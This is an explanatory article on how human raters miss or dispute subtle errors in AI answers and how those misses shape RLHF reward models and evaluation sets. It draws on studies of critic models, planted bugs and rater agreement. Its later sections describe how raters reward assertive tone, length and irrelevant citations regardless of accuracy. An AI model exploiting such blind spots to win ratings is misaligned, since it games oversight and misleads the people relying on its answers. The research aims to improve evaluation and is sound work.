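# How human raters miss and dispute subtle AI errors, and what this does to reward models and evaluation sets

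## What is a subtle error, and how do human ratings become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Companies that build chatbots pay raters to read answers and say which ones are better. Developers then use the ratings to train models and to build evaluation sets, which are collections of questions and judged answers for measuring later models. Both uses depend on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer, but raters often miss real faults or disagree about whether an answer has one.

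Here, a subtle error means a real fault that a competent rater can easily miss. Most raters notice a conspicuous error, such as a refusal to answer or broken formatting, on first reading. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that as ChatGPT grows more accurate, its mistakes grow more subtle and raters have trouble spotting them.

### One line of Python

Suppose a user asks for a function, in the programming language Python, that makes a list of n empty lists. A chatbot answers:

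```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study in which raters deliberately put bugs into ChatGPT's code and the researchers measured who could find them. The line looks right. The inner brackets make an empty list, the outer brackets put it inside another list, and `* n` repeats the inner list n times. For n = 3, the function returns `[[], [], []]`, which is what the user wanted to see.

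Python does not copy the empty list when it repeats it, though. It stores three references to one and the same list, rather like three entries in an address book for a single house. A change made through one entry therefore turns up in all of them:

```python
rows = n_lists(3)
rows[0].append("milk")
rows    # [['milk'], ['milk'], ['milk']]
```

The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new empty list each time. Its output is the same as the incorrect version's until someone modifies one of the inner lists.

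That identical output is one reason a reader misses the error. Another is that the same idiom works correctly with numbers. The expression `[0] * n` gives n zeros, and a program can replace one without changing the rest. The harm also appears elsewhere, in whatever code later fills the lists. To catch the error, a reader has to recall a fact about Python that nothing in the line suggests.

Knowing the fact does not always prevent the mistake. The Python documentation's *Built-in Types* page says that this behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers", but it has caught experienced ones too. In a 2015 comment in the Python bug tracker thread *interning and list comprehension leads to unexpected behavior*, Steven D'Aprano, one of Python's developers, complained that he had just misread the manual as saying that Python copies the items, "despite knowing that they aren't" copied. He misread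 a manual, not a program, so the anecdote proves little about code review, but it does show that an expert can fail to recall what he knows when he needs it. Six years later, a user reported the behaviour as a bug in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*. D'Aprano (2021) closed the report as "not a bug" and conceded that beginners sometimes find the behaviour confusing.

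A conspicuous error in the same function would be a missing bracket, which causes a syntax error before the program runs, or code in the wrong language, such as JavaScript. Either is probably less harmful than the shared list. The user can fix a missing bracket in a minute, whereas the shared list may corrupt data for weeks before anyone traces the cause. Salience, meaning how strongly a feature of an answer draws attention, is different from importance.

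McAleese and colleagues' figure for this example contains a second function, `reverse_list`, a few lines from the bug that everyone was looking for. It returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item and keeps the order unchanged; reversing a list takes `[::-1]`. McAleese and colleagues don't comment on this error, which may be ChatGPT's or a slip in drawing the figure.

### Hard to see, made on purpose, or in dispute

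Discussions of rating quality often fail to separate how hard an error is to see, where it came from, and how raters judged it.

A natural error is one that the model made by itself in ordinary use, while a planted error is one that a person or a program put into an answer on purpose. Researchers plant errors so that they know where each error is and can count who missed it. Somebody has to find a natural error before anybody can count the misses, which skews the sample. McAleese and colleagues used both sorts. Their natural bugs, which raters had already caught during routine work on ChatGPT, were easier to find and less severe, on average, than the planted ones. This doesn't show that planted errors are subtler in general, because the comparison left out natural errors that nobody had caught, a limit the paper acknowledges. The planting was also adversarial, in that the researchers asked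 raters to check that an AI model hunting for bugs missed each planted bug in at least one of three tries.

Planted errors may also differ in form from natural ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares students' real programming mistakes with a language model's imitations. Human judges took 164 of the 196 imitations for student work and rated them more plausible than the real mistakes, with a mean score of 4.27 against 3.78. The imitations tended to contain a single textbook-like bug, while the students' errors were more diffuse. The study did not examine errors in AI answers, so the result is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that performance on planted bugs carries over to natural ones.

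A miss is a real error that a rater does not report. A dispute is a difference between raters' verdicts, and either can occur without the other. If every rater overlooks an error for the same reason, they agree and are wrong, which is a shared miss. Raters can also disagree about an answer that contains no error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They sort raters' responses into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, artifacts of how the question was asked, and answers from people with no real view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

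Ghafouri and colleagues aim this criticism mainly at questions of value, and they accept that it is weaker where one answer is plainly better than the other. Whether `n_lists` returns separate lists is a question of fact, so if two raters disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Averaging their opinions is a poor way to find out which one.

An agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

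### From a rating to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions in conversation. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater compares them.

In the running example, one answer might use the correct line with no explanation, and the other might use `[[]] * n` with a friendly paragraph about how it works. The rater marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, common practice is to reduce that mark to a record of which answer won. The record leaves out anything the rater thought about brackets, tone or length. If the friendly answer won despite its bug, we can't tell from the record whether the rater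 saw the bug and forgave it or never saw it.

The developers next train a reward model on these records. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number for a question and answer instead of text. Training pushes the number up for answers that raters chose and down for those they rejected. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 questions at this stage.

Finally, developers train the chatbot using the reward model. The chatbot answers a further set of questions (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for quality, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. No rater reads the answers at this stage. The reward model scores them using the patterns it learned from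 the rated pairs, whether those patterns are good or bad.

Training recipes in 2026 are longer and more varied than this. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. AI models now supply much of the feedback that once came from people, and for mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. These checks reduce the dependence on raters, but only for faults they happen to test for. For example, a test that compares the output of `n_lists(3)` with `[[], [], []]` passes both the faulty version and the correct one.

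Evaluation sets also use ratings. A rater's verdict, or the majority verdict of several raters, becomes the gold label, which the set treats as correct. If the raters had marked `[[]] * n` as correct, a later model would lose a point for pointing out the shared list.

### The formula behind the reward model

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to raters' choices. The standard rule is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

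P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A and B are two answers to the same question, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model's scores, r(A) and r(B), can be any numbers, positive or negative. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

The formula comes from assuming that each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that A's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the expression above. A's probability of winning is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by 1 point, and about 0.95 when A leads by 3 points.

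The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score therefore means nothing on its own, and comparisons between answers to the same question can't establish that an answer scoring 4 on one question is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points below. When raters prefer the buggy function, a reward model that correctly scores it lower receives the larger penalty, and training pushes the model toward scoring the buggy function higher.

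If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points. A 50–50 split gives a lead of zero. The cause of the split doesn't change the result, whether half the raters missed a bug or half prefer shorter answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the formula does not imply that human values are a single number. The score represents whatever raters were responding to in the answers they saw. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the reward model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes. Subtle errors are difficult to handle because what raters prefer can differ from what is correct.

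### A batch of 1,000 answers

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers illustrates the consequences. In it, 100 answers contain a subtle error and 900 are sound, so the prevalence of errors is 10%. Each rater catches 30% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but raters do miss errors in practice. McAleese and colleagues report hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless".

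One rater working through the whole batch would on average produce these counts:

| | Rater reports an error | Rater reports nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed answers | 30 | 70 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound answers | 18 (false alarms) | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

This rater rarely flags a sound answer, but 18 of the 48 reports are still false alarms because sound answers far outnumber flawed ones. A pass from the rater lowers the chance that an answer is flawed only from 10% to 7.4%, since 70 of the 952 passed answers are flawed.

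If a second rater has the same abilities and misses errors independently of the first, both raters report the error in 9 of the 100 flawed answers, exactly one reports it in 42, and neither does in 49. A supervisor could look into the 42 disputes, but nothing flags the 49 errors that both raters missed. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because two raters who overlook errors for the same reasons will overlook many of the same ones. In the extreme case, the second rater misses the same 70 errors as the first and catches nothing new.

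## How often do raters miss errors, and do natural errors divide them more than planted ones?

The 30% catch rate for subtle errors in the batch of 1,000 answers was invented, but OpenAI researchers measured a similar rate in 2022, when raters looked for flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Other studies found rates from about 30% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from who the raters are and how narrowly an error is defined for them. Some comes from whether researchers plant the error, ask a second person to read the answer, or run the answer through automatic tests.

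### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked raters to find faults in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the narrator praises a king, and the last words, "Minecraft Steve", reveal that the kingdom is in a video game. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom and doesn't mention the game. A rater who skims the ending, or has never heard of Minecraft, would see nothing wrong with the summary.

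Raters judged three kinds of summary, each with and without help, making six conditions. A model wrote the first kind. A person wrote the second kind honestly, then wrote a misleading summary with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. For each question, six raters who had not seen the text before took one condition each. In the unaided conditions, they listed every fault they could think of. In the aided conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a critic, an AI model that points out possible errors, and could accept, edit or ignore them. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and the raters had no time limit. Their instructions were to read only as much as they needed, but to take long enough to cover all possible faults at least 90% of the time.

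Miss rates are clearest for the misleading summaries, because their writers had recorded the flaws. Unaided raters missed 73% of the flaws and aided raters missed 55%, each with a standard error of 5 points. The writers designed these flaws to get past a reader, so the rates are probably closer to a worst case than to an average.

Nobody had a list of the faults in the model's own summaries. Unaided raters reported a fault in 54% of them and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while aided raters reported one in 78% and gave 4.9. Some of the extra reports could be false alarms, since a rater who sees eight complaints might accept a bad one. Saunders and colleagues tested for this on the misleading summaries by asking the people who wrote them to judge every critique. They accepted 73% of the critiques from unaided raters and 71% of those from aided raters, so the help doesn't seem to have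 made raters much more likely to accept bad complaints. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These results are fairly reassuring, although someone who planted one flaw is unlikely to judge complaints about the rest of the summary neutrally.

The 54% is a share of all summaries, so it is still not a catch rate. If exactly 78% of the model's summaries had a real fault and every unaided report was correct, unaided raters caught 69% of the flawed summaries (54 of every 78). The true share would be lower if aided raters also missed faults, which they surely did. The critic helped raters find more major and critical faults, but it increased minor complaints by more. Those were mostly about content that the summary had left out, and whether a paragraph-long summary should have mentioned some detail is often a matter of opinion.

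### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues looked for errors that raters had missed in ChatGPT's training data. They took answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Second raters working without help gave only 6% of such answers a poor rating. Separately, a critic model commented on the answers, and raters reviewed the ones where it flagged a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

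The 6% is a share of the "flawless" answers that a second rater judged, but the 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged, so the two figures don't show that the critic made raters four times as good at finding errors. If the critic flags a fraction f of all "flawless" answers, raters mark down 0.24 × f of the total. If f is one half, that makes 12%, twice the unaided rate. If f is one quarter, it makes 6%, which is no improvement. McAleese and colleagues don't report f. The critic also presumably flags worse answers more often than good ones, so a second rater working without critiques would probably mark down more than 6% of the flagged answers. A fair test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters and show the critique to only one of them.

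The second rater also misses errors, so neither percentage measures how often the first rater was wrong. If second raters catch a share c of the remaining errors, then 6%/c of the "flawless" answers are flawed, which is 10% when c is 60% and 20% when c is 30%. c could plausibly be low, because the first rater has already caught the most obvious errors. But some of the 6% may be differences of taste, which would lower the estimate.

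Raters also did poorly on code, even though they worked under much better conditions. In the same study, they reviewed programs with planted bugs and could run the code and look things up. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. AI critics still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the raters did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the brevity of the raters' reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. The bugs were also harder than usual because they had been planted adversarially.

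### Trained experts with narrow criteria

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result. The researchers built ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with no planted errors. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students practised on sample cases, then labelled the answers, spending about six minutes on each. A second person verified every label. Annotators marked an answer wrong only if its reasoning was invalid, it broke a stated requirement, it was unfaithful to the text supplied, or it got a fact wrong. The team removed the 3.8% of cases where the verdict was subjective or depended on another kind of fault, such as grammar.

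To check how well people can do this, experts judged 35 answers in each of six settings (three tasks, two models). Their average F1 score was 95.7. F1 combines recall (R), the share of real errors that a rater reports, with precision (P), the share of reports that are right. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect rater scores 100.

That average conceals a difference between the two models, which is clearer from recall alone:

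| Task given to the model | Recall on GPT-4's errors | Recall on Llama 2's errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write a maths problem that meets set requirements | 81.8% | 96.7% |
| Check a claim against evidence | 95.5% | 100% |
| Decide whether a question can be answered | 86.4% | 100% |

Averaged over the tasks, the experts missed 12% of GPT-4's errors and only 1% of Llama 2's. GPT-4 was the stronger model, and its errors may have been subtler. But the samples are small. Around 22 of the 35 GPT-4 answers in each setting were flawed, so one more miss would lower recall by four or five points.

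ReaLMistake shows that people can find most of a model's own errors when the errors to look for are clearly defined, but not that ordinary raters do so in ordinary work. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers that needed only school mathematics and Wikipedia-level knowledge. Between 62% and 81% of the answers contained an error, so the experts had good reason to expect one. The errors also aren't quite natural, because they don't come from everyday use. For one task, the team had GPT-4 insert false details into questions to test whether the models would detect them. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for detecting AI falsehoods, separates errors that arise naturally from those that researchers elicit under arranged conditions and those that they construct outright. ReaLMistake's errors seem closest to the elicited kind.

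### Long proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, since one bad step is easy to miss among dozens of good ones. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 proofs by six AI models and had them judged by 13 raters, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs were each graded by two raters, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

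Dekoninck and colleagues convert this 90.4% agreement rate into an error rate by assuming that each rater is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%. This formula treats misses and false alarms as equally likely, but the paper also reports that most disagreements arose because one rater had overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose that way, two raters with a miss rate m would split only on incorrect proofs, with probability 2m(1 − m) on each. Around 57% of the proofs in the corpus were incorrect, so the overall disagreement rate is 0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096, and m is about 9%.

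Nine per cent is still a good result, but the true miss rate could be considerably higher with the same data, because when raters miss the same error it counts as agreement. The raters also had help from an official solution where one existed and, after the first few hundred proofs, usually from a model's summary of possible problems.

Graders of students' proofs seem to disagree for the same reason. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 86.7% of their marks for the quality of a solution, and where they differed, one of them had often missed an error. The students' work contained no AI errors, but the finding supports the broader view that when two competent people disagree on a factual question, one of them has often missed something.

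*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI-based checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions still held after revision. We can't calculate the internal review's miss rate because we don't know how many other mistakes it had caught.

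Experts raise false alarms too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the reviews of ten other results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One reviewer read the text correctly but found an apparent error, because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. Checking the typeset source restored the bar and resolved the error.

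### When raters must also say where the error is

Raters look much less reliable in studies that ask them to mark the exact words that are wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that only 45.3% of 108 marks human raters had made on descriptions generated from data held up when rechecked. The researchers also rechecked marks made by AI models and accepted 49.5% of them. Those accepted marks overlapped with the human ones by only 24% of characters, or 51% on a looser measure. The human raters had apparently missed a fair number of real errors and reported quite a few doubtful ones.

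In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the F1 score for the overlap between their marks ranged from 0.11 to 0.20 on one measure and from 0.28 to 0.34 on another.

Raters disagree less than these low figures suggest. One person may mark a wrong date and another the whole sentence around it, though both have seen the same error. Belikova and Rykov compared each person's marks on 154 AI-written texts with the majority view of the other raters. The average F1 score was 0.29 when only identical boundaries counted as a match, but 0.65 when they counted the characters that both sides had marked. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where an error begins and ends.

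### The case that natural errors are more divisive

The most cited hint that natural errors divide raters more than planted ones comes from McAleese and colleagues, who measured agreement about critiques of code in two ways. Each rater saw four critiques of the same program and scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught a known bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained nitpicks or made-up problems. On programs with planted bugs, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was clearly highest on whether a critique caught the known bug.

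McAleese and colleagues also checked whether two raters preferred the same critique overall. Raters often disagreed when the code was an ordinary ChatGPT answer with a low rating and nobody had told them what was wrong with it. They agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a reference description (a written note of the known error). The researchers suspect that low agreement on unaltered code made the reward model worse, and therefore the critics, when they trained without planted bugs.

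The data don't establish that natural errors are ambiguous and planted errors are clear-cut. The raters were judging critiques, so two of them could agree that a program was broken and still disagree about which complaint was more useful. They could also agree on the better critique after both missing a worse bug that neither critique mentioned. The high agreement about the known bug is weak evidence of how well raters find bugs, because a rater who has the description in front of them only needs to check whether the critique makes the same point. The researchers also broke ties at random, which may have added to the contrast. If two critiques of an ordinary answer are equally useless, random tie-breaking pushes agreement toward 50%.

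The description is a bigger problem for the inference. Raters had a description for the planted bugs but not for the ordinary answers, so the kind of error and the amount of information changed together. McAleese and colleagues suggest that the information explains the difference, because a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete to judge against.

The natural bugs in McAleese and colleagues' evaluation set are also an odd sample, since raters had already caught every one. They were milder than the planted bugs and also easier, judged by how often a human-written critique covered all the serious problems. The net effect on disputes is unclear, because easy bugs should produce fewer, since more raters see them, but mild bugs might produce more, since raters can differ about how much a small fault matters. The programs may also have differed in length. In the training data, answers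 with planted bugs averaged 396 tokens (pieces of words or code), against 313 for unaltered answers. The kinds of bug differed too, and a critic trained mostly on planted bugs learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of an error's origin from that of the description. It would cross natural and planted errors with the presence and absence of a description. The agreement data from McAleese and colleagues fill three of the four cells:

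| | No reference description | Reference description |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural error** | Ordinary low-rated code answers: low agreement | Bugs that a rater had already caught and described |
| **Planted error** | No data | Planted bugs: higher agreement |

Let N0 and N1 be the rates of agreement on natural errors without and with a description, and P0 and P1 the same for planted errors. The contrast that invites the inference is P1 − N0, which splits into two parts:

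P1 − N0 = (N1 − N0) + (P1 − N1)

The first bracket is the effect of adding a description to natural errors. The second is the effect of planting errors when raters have a description either way. Suppose N0 is 60% and P1 is 80%, a difference of 20 points. If N1 is 78%, the description accounts for 18 of those points. If N1 is 62%, it accounts for only 2, and planting accounts for the other 18.

McAleese and colleagues do have natural bugs with descriptions, but somebody had already caught those bugs, while the natural answers without descriptions are a random sample of low-rated answers. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the description with the effect of choosing clearer bugs. The empty cell, planted bugs without descriptions (P0), is arguably the most important, because raters in everyday work have no description and the comparison that matters for them is N0 against P0.

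A good version of the experiment needs natural errors that can be found without relying on a person to notice them. For code, automatic tests can find them. McAleese and colleagues did something like this in a side experiment on programming-contest problems. They collected many ChatGPT solutions to each problem, ran the tests, and paired a solution that passed with one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code, and their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. For answers that tests can't check, a panel of experts would have to check every answer in a random sample, which would be expensive.

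The planted errors should then match the natural ones in type, severity and answer length. But they shouldn't be matched on how often raters catch them, because that would remove one of the differences the experiment is supposed to measure. One person should write all the descriptions in the same style. That person shouldn't rate the answers, because in the bug-planting work, raters typically gave their own critiques higher scores than independent raters did.

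Raters, assigned at random, would judge the answers themselves and see no answer more than once. Miss rates would come from the two cells without descriptions, since a rater who has read a description can't meaningfully miss the error. Agreement would come from the scores raters give the answers in all four cells. The batch should also contain sound answers, including some with a description of an error that isn't there. Without these, raters who flag everything would look excellent at finding errors, and those who believe every description would look consistent.

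### The nearest evidence from 2025 and 2026

No published experiment appears to have filled all four cells. One reason is that natural errors are hard to collect. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had AI models plant 8,808 bugs in programs for *Tricky²* because they considered it infeasible to gather naturally occurring model bugs at scale. They say researchers often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, and companies restrict access to theirs. Code-review experiments with people have also relied on planted errors. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), which tracked reviewers' eye movements, used code that people had written before AI coding assistants arrived. The researchers planted faults in it and told some reviewers that an AI tool had produced certain parts. This design can show how the label changes a reviewer's behaviour, but the faults were not ones a model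 had made in ordinary use.

Planted errors also seem easier to locate than natural ones. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a medical benchmark, contains 300 answers in which a model planted a single error, and 40 wrong answers from an existing collection, which it treats as natural even though a model generated them too. A spot check of the planted errors found no problems. For the other 40, three AI models marked where the error was and agreed closely with one another, but a human expert who examined 18 of their marks fully accepted only one, which suggests that the models made a similar mistake. Many of these wrong answers reversed the source's whole conclusion, so there was no single wrong phrase to mark.

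*OptArgus* (2026) describes a related difficulty with AI-written optimization models, which are mathematical descriptions of planning problems. A single natural case may contain several interacting errors, and some apparent errors are only consequences of an earlier one. Experts would have had trouble sorting these errors into fine subtypes consistently, so they labelled each case as a whole. If this is typical, natural errors should cause more disputes than planted ones about exactly what went wrong, even among raters who agree that something did.

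Planted errors can also be easier to see because they read badly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on contradictions that a model inserted into research papers, and warns that awkward wording may give the contradictions away. Human raters checked 50 of them and gave lower marks for how well they fitted the surrounding text. But the planted bugs that McAleese and colleagues collected were harder to catch than their natural ones, so planting can make errors easier or harder to catch, depending on who does it and how hard they try.

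Natural errors do divide experts. In *GTBench* (2026), two specialists graded AI answers to graph-theory problems, and their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.57 for one style of prompt and 0.52 for another. Without planted errors for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.57 is low for this kind of task.

The idea that subtler errors cause more disputes may be right, but its support is also weaker than it may seem. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) argues, from a study of Persian idioms and proverbs, that strong models produce more borderline errors and so lower agreement between raters. Two native speakers did agree most often, 94% of the time, on answers from Qwen3-235B, which fabricated many expressions outright. They agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's answers and 86.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. After correction for chance, however, agreement was lowest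 on Qwen3's answers, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for Claude.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors in professional Chinese writing because real ones were scarce. Three commercial proofreading programs found an average of only about 4 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters in published professional texts. The finished benchmark has 49 per 10,000, though that count includes punctuation errors and the count for published texts does not. Two raters judged whether each of 200 planted errors and 200 real ones looked natural or artificial, with 50 errors of each of four types in both sets. They agreed with each other on 84% of the planted errors and 80% of the real ones.

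The difference is in the expected direction, but it is about the size of its own standard error. A study would need roughly 1,450 errors in each set to detect a true gap of four points reliably. Correcting for chance makes the gap look much larger. One rater called 89.5% of the real errors natural and the other 79.5%, so they would have agreed 73% of the time by chance. Kappa is about 0.25 for the real errors and 0.61 for the planted ones, partly because nearly all the verdicts on real errors fell on one side, which tends to lower kappa. Kai and colleagues also showed the raters texts that they knew contained errors and asked only about style, so the two raters might have agreed to the same extent about errors that neither would have found alone.

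## What makes an error in a fluent answer easy to overlook?

Raters probably miss so many errors partly because some features of an answer are much easier to judge than others. A rater can see within a second that a chatbot has refused to answer, and can judge layout, tone and length at a glance. Checking a date, or whether a summary matches a 2,000-word article, can take minutes. According to the salience hypothesis, raters have limited attention and give most of it to the features that are easy to judge, so whether they catch an error depends more on how much effort it takes to check than on how much harm it does.

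If this is right, a refusal should lower an answer's overall score more than a false statement does. Changing an easily judged feature, such as tone, should also change how many factual errors raters report, even if the answer's accuracy stays the same.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both predictions. They started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these, people had written the rest, and no errors were planted. Crowd raters marked each text yes or no for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claims beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using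 whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the expected score of a text with no errors, each e indicates whether raters marked that kind of error, and each weight w is the expected drop in score when the error is present. They used a version of linear regression called Lasso, which sets a weight to zero if that kind of error adds little to the prediction. Six kinds of error had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The four kinds with zero weight each occurred in less than 1% of texts, so their zero weights are weak evidence about whether raters care about them.

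This fits the salience hypothesis, but it has other explanations. A refusal gives the user nothing, so even an attentive rater might reasonably deduct more for it than for one wrong detail. The factual-error marks also came from crowd raters, who agreed less about them (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94). If raters overlook many factual errors, some of the texts marked as correct are false, which makes factual errors appear to affect the score less than they do.

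To check attention, the experiment also showed some raters a text that the model had written for a different request. Being off topic doesn't make a text less true, and the instructions told raters to judge truth regardless of the request, but they still marked these texts as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it influence how they judge individual errors. If so, a good first impression could lead raters to miss errors, just as a bad one seems to have led them to mark errors that weren't there.

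### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 texts in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language, and some texts had no such instruction. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. To estimate the true error rates, they labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The rates for factual errors were:

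| Tone | Reported by crowd raters | Found by the authors | Crowd rate as a share of the authors' rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowd raters reported the most factual errors in cautious texts, where the authors found the fewest, and the fewest in assertive texts, where the authors found more. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

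The last column understates how often a single rater catches an error, because each crowd verdict is a majority vote of four raters, with a tie counting as half. If each rater catches an error with probability p, independently of the others and with no false alarms, the share of errors caught in the combined verdict is 3p² − 2p³. The 21% for texts with no instruction then means that individual raters catch about 30% of errors. They catch about 55% in cautious texts and 18% in assertive ones. If some of the reports are false alarms, the true catch rates are lower.

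The authors' percentages match small counts of flawed texts, with 14 out of 57 in the assertive tone, 12 out of 59 with no instruction, and 6 out of 48 in the cautious tone. The gap between crowd and authors is about 6 points wider for assertive texts than for texts with no instruction, which is less than the standard error of roughly 8 points. The gap differs by 17 points between assertive and cautious texts, about twice the standard error. The result is therefore better evidence that caution makes raters suspicious than that extra confidence makes them less alert.

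Another weakness is that the authors served as the experts and knew their own hypothesis. The models date from 2023 and were far weaker than those of 2026, whose errors may be harder to spot in any tone. The assertive and cautious texts also made different claims, so the errors in one may have been harder to spot than those in the other, regardless of tone. A better test would put the same false claim in both an assertive and a cautious text.

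Raters' scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with their scores for assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity of language. It is unclear whether raters reward assertiveness or see good answers as more assertive. If they reward it, training on their scores could make models more assertive without making them more accurate.

### Length and citations

Raters can also see citations more easily than they can check them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by chatbots with web search. For around 800 conversations, an AI model then checked whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it. The researchers added the counts of each type to a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that connects reward-model scores to raters' choices. Supporting citations had a coefficient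 of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much. An advantage of 0.27 turns an even contest into a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.33, although the effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions. All these results are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations, for instance, may have won because they also covered more of the topic.

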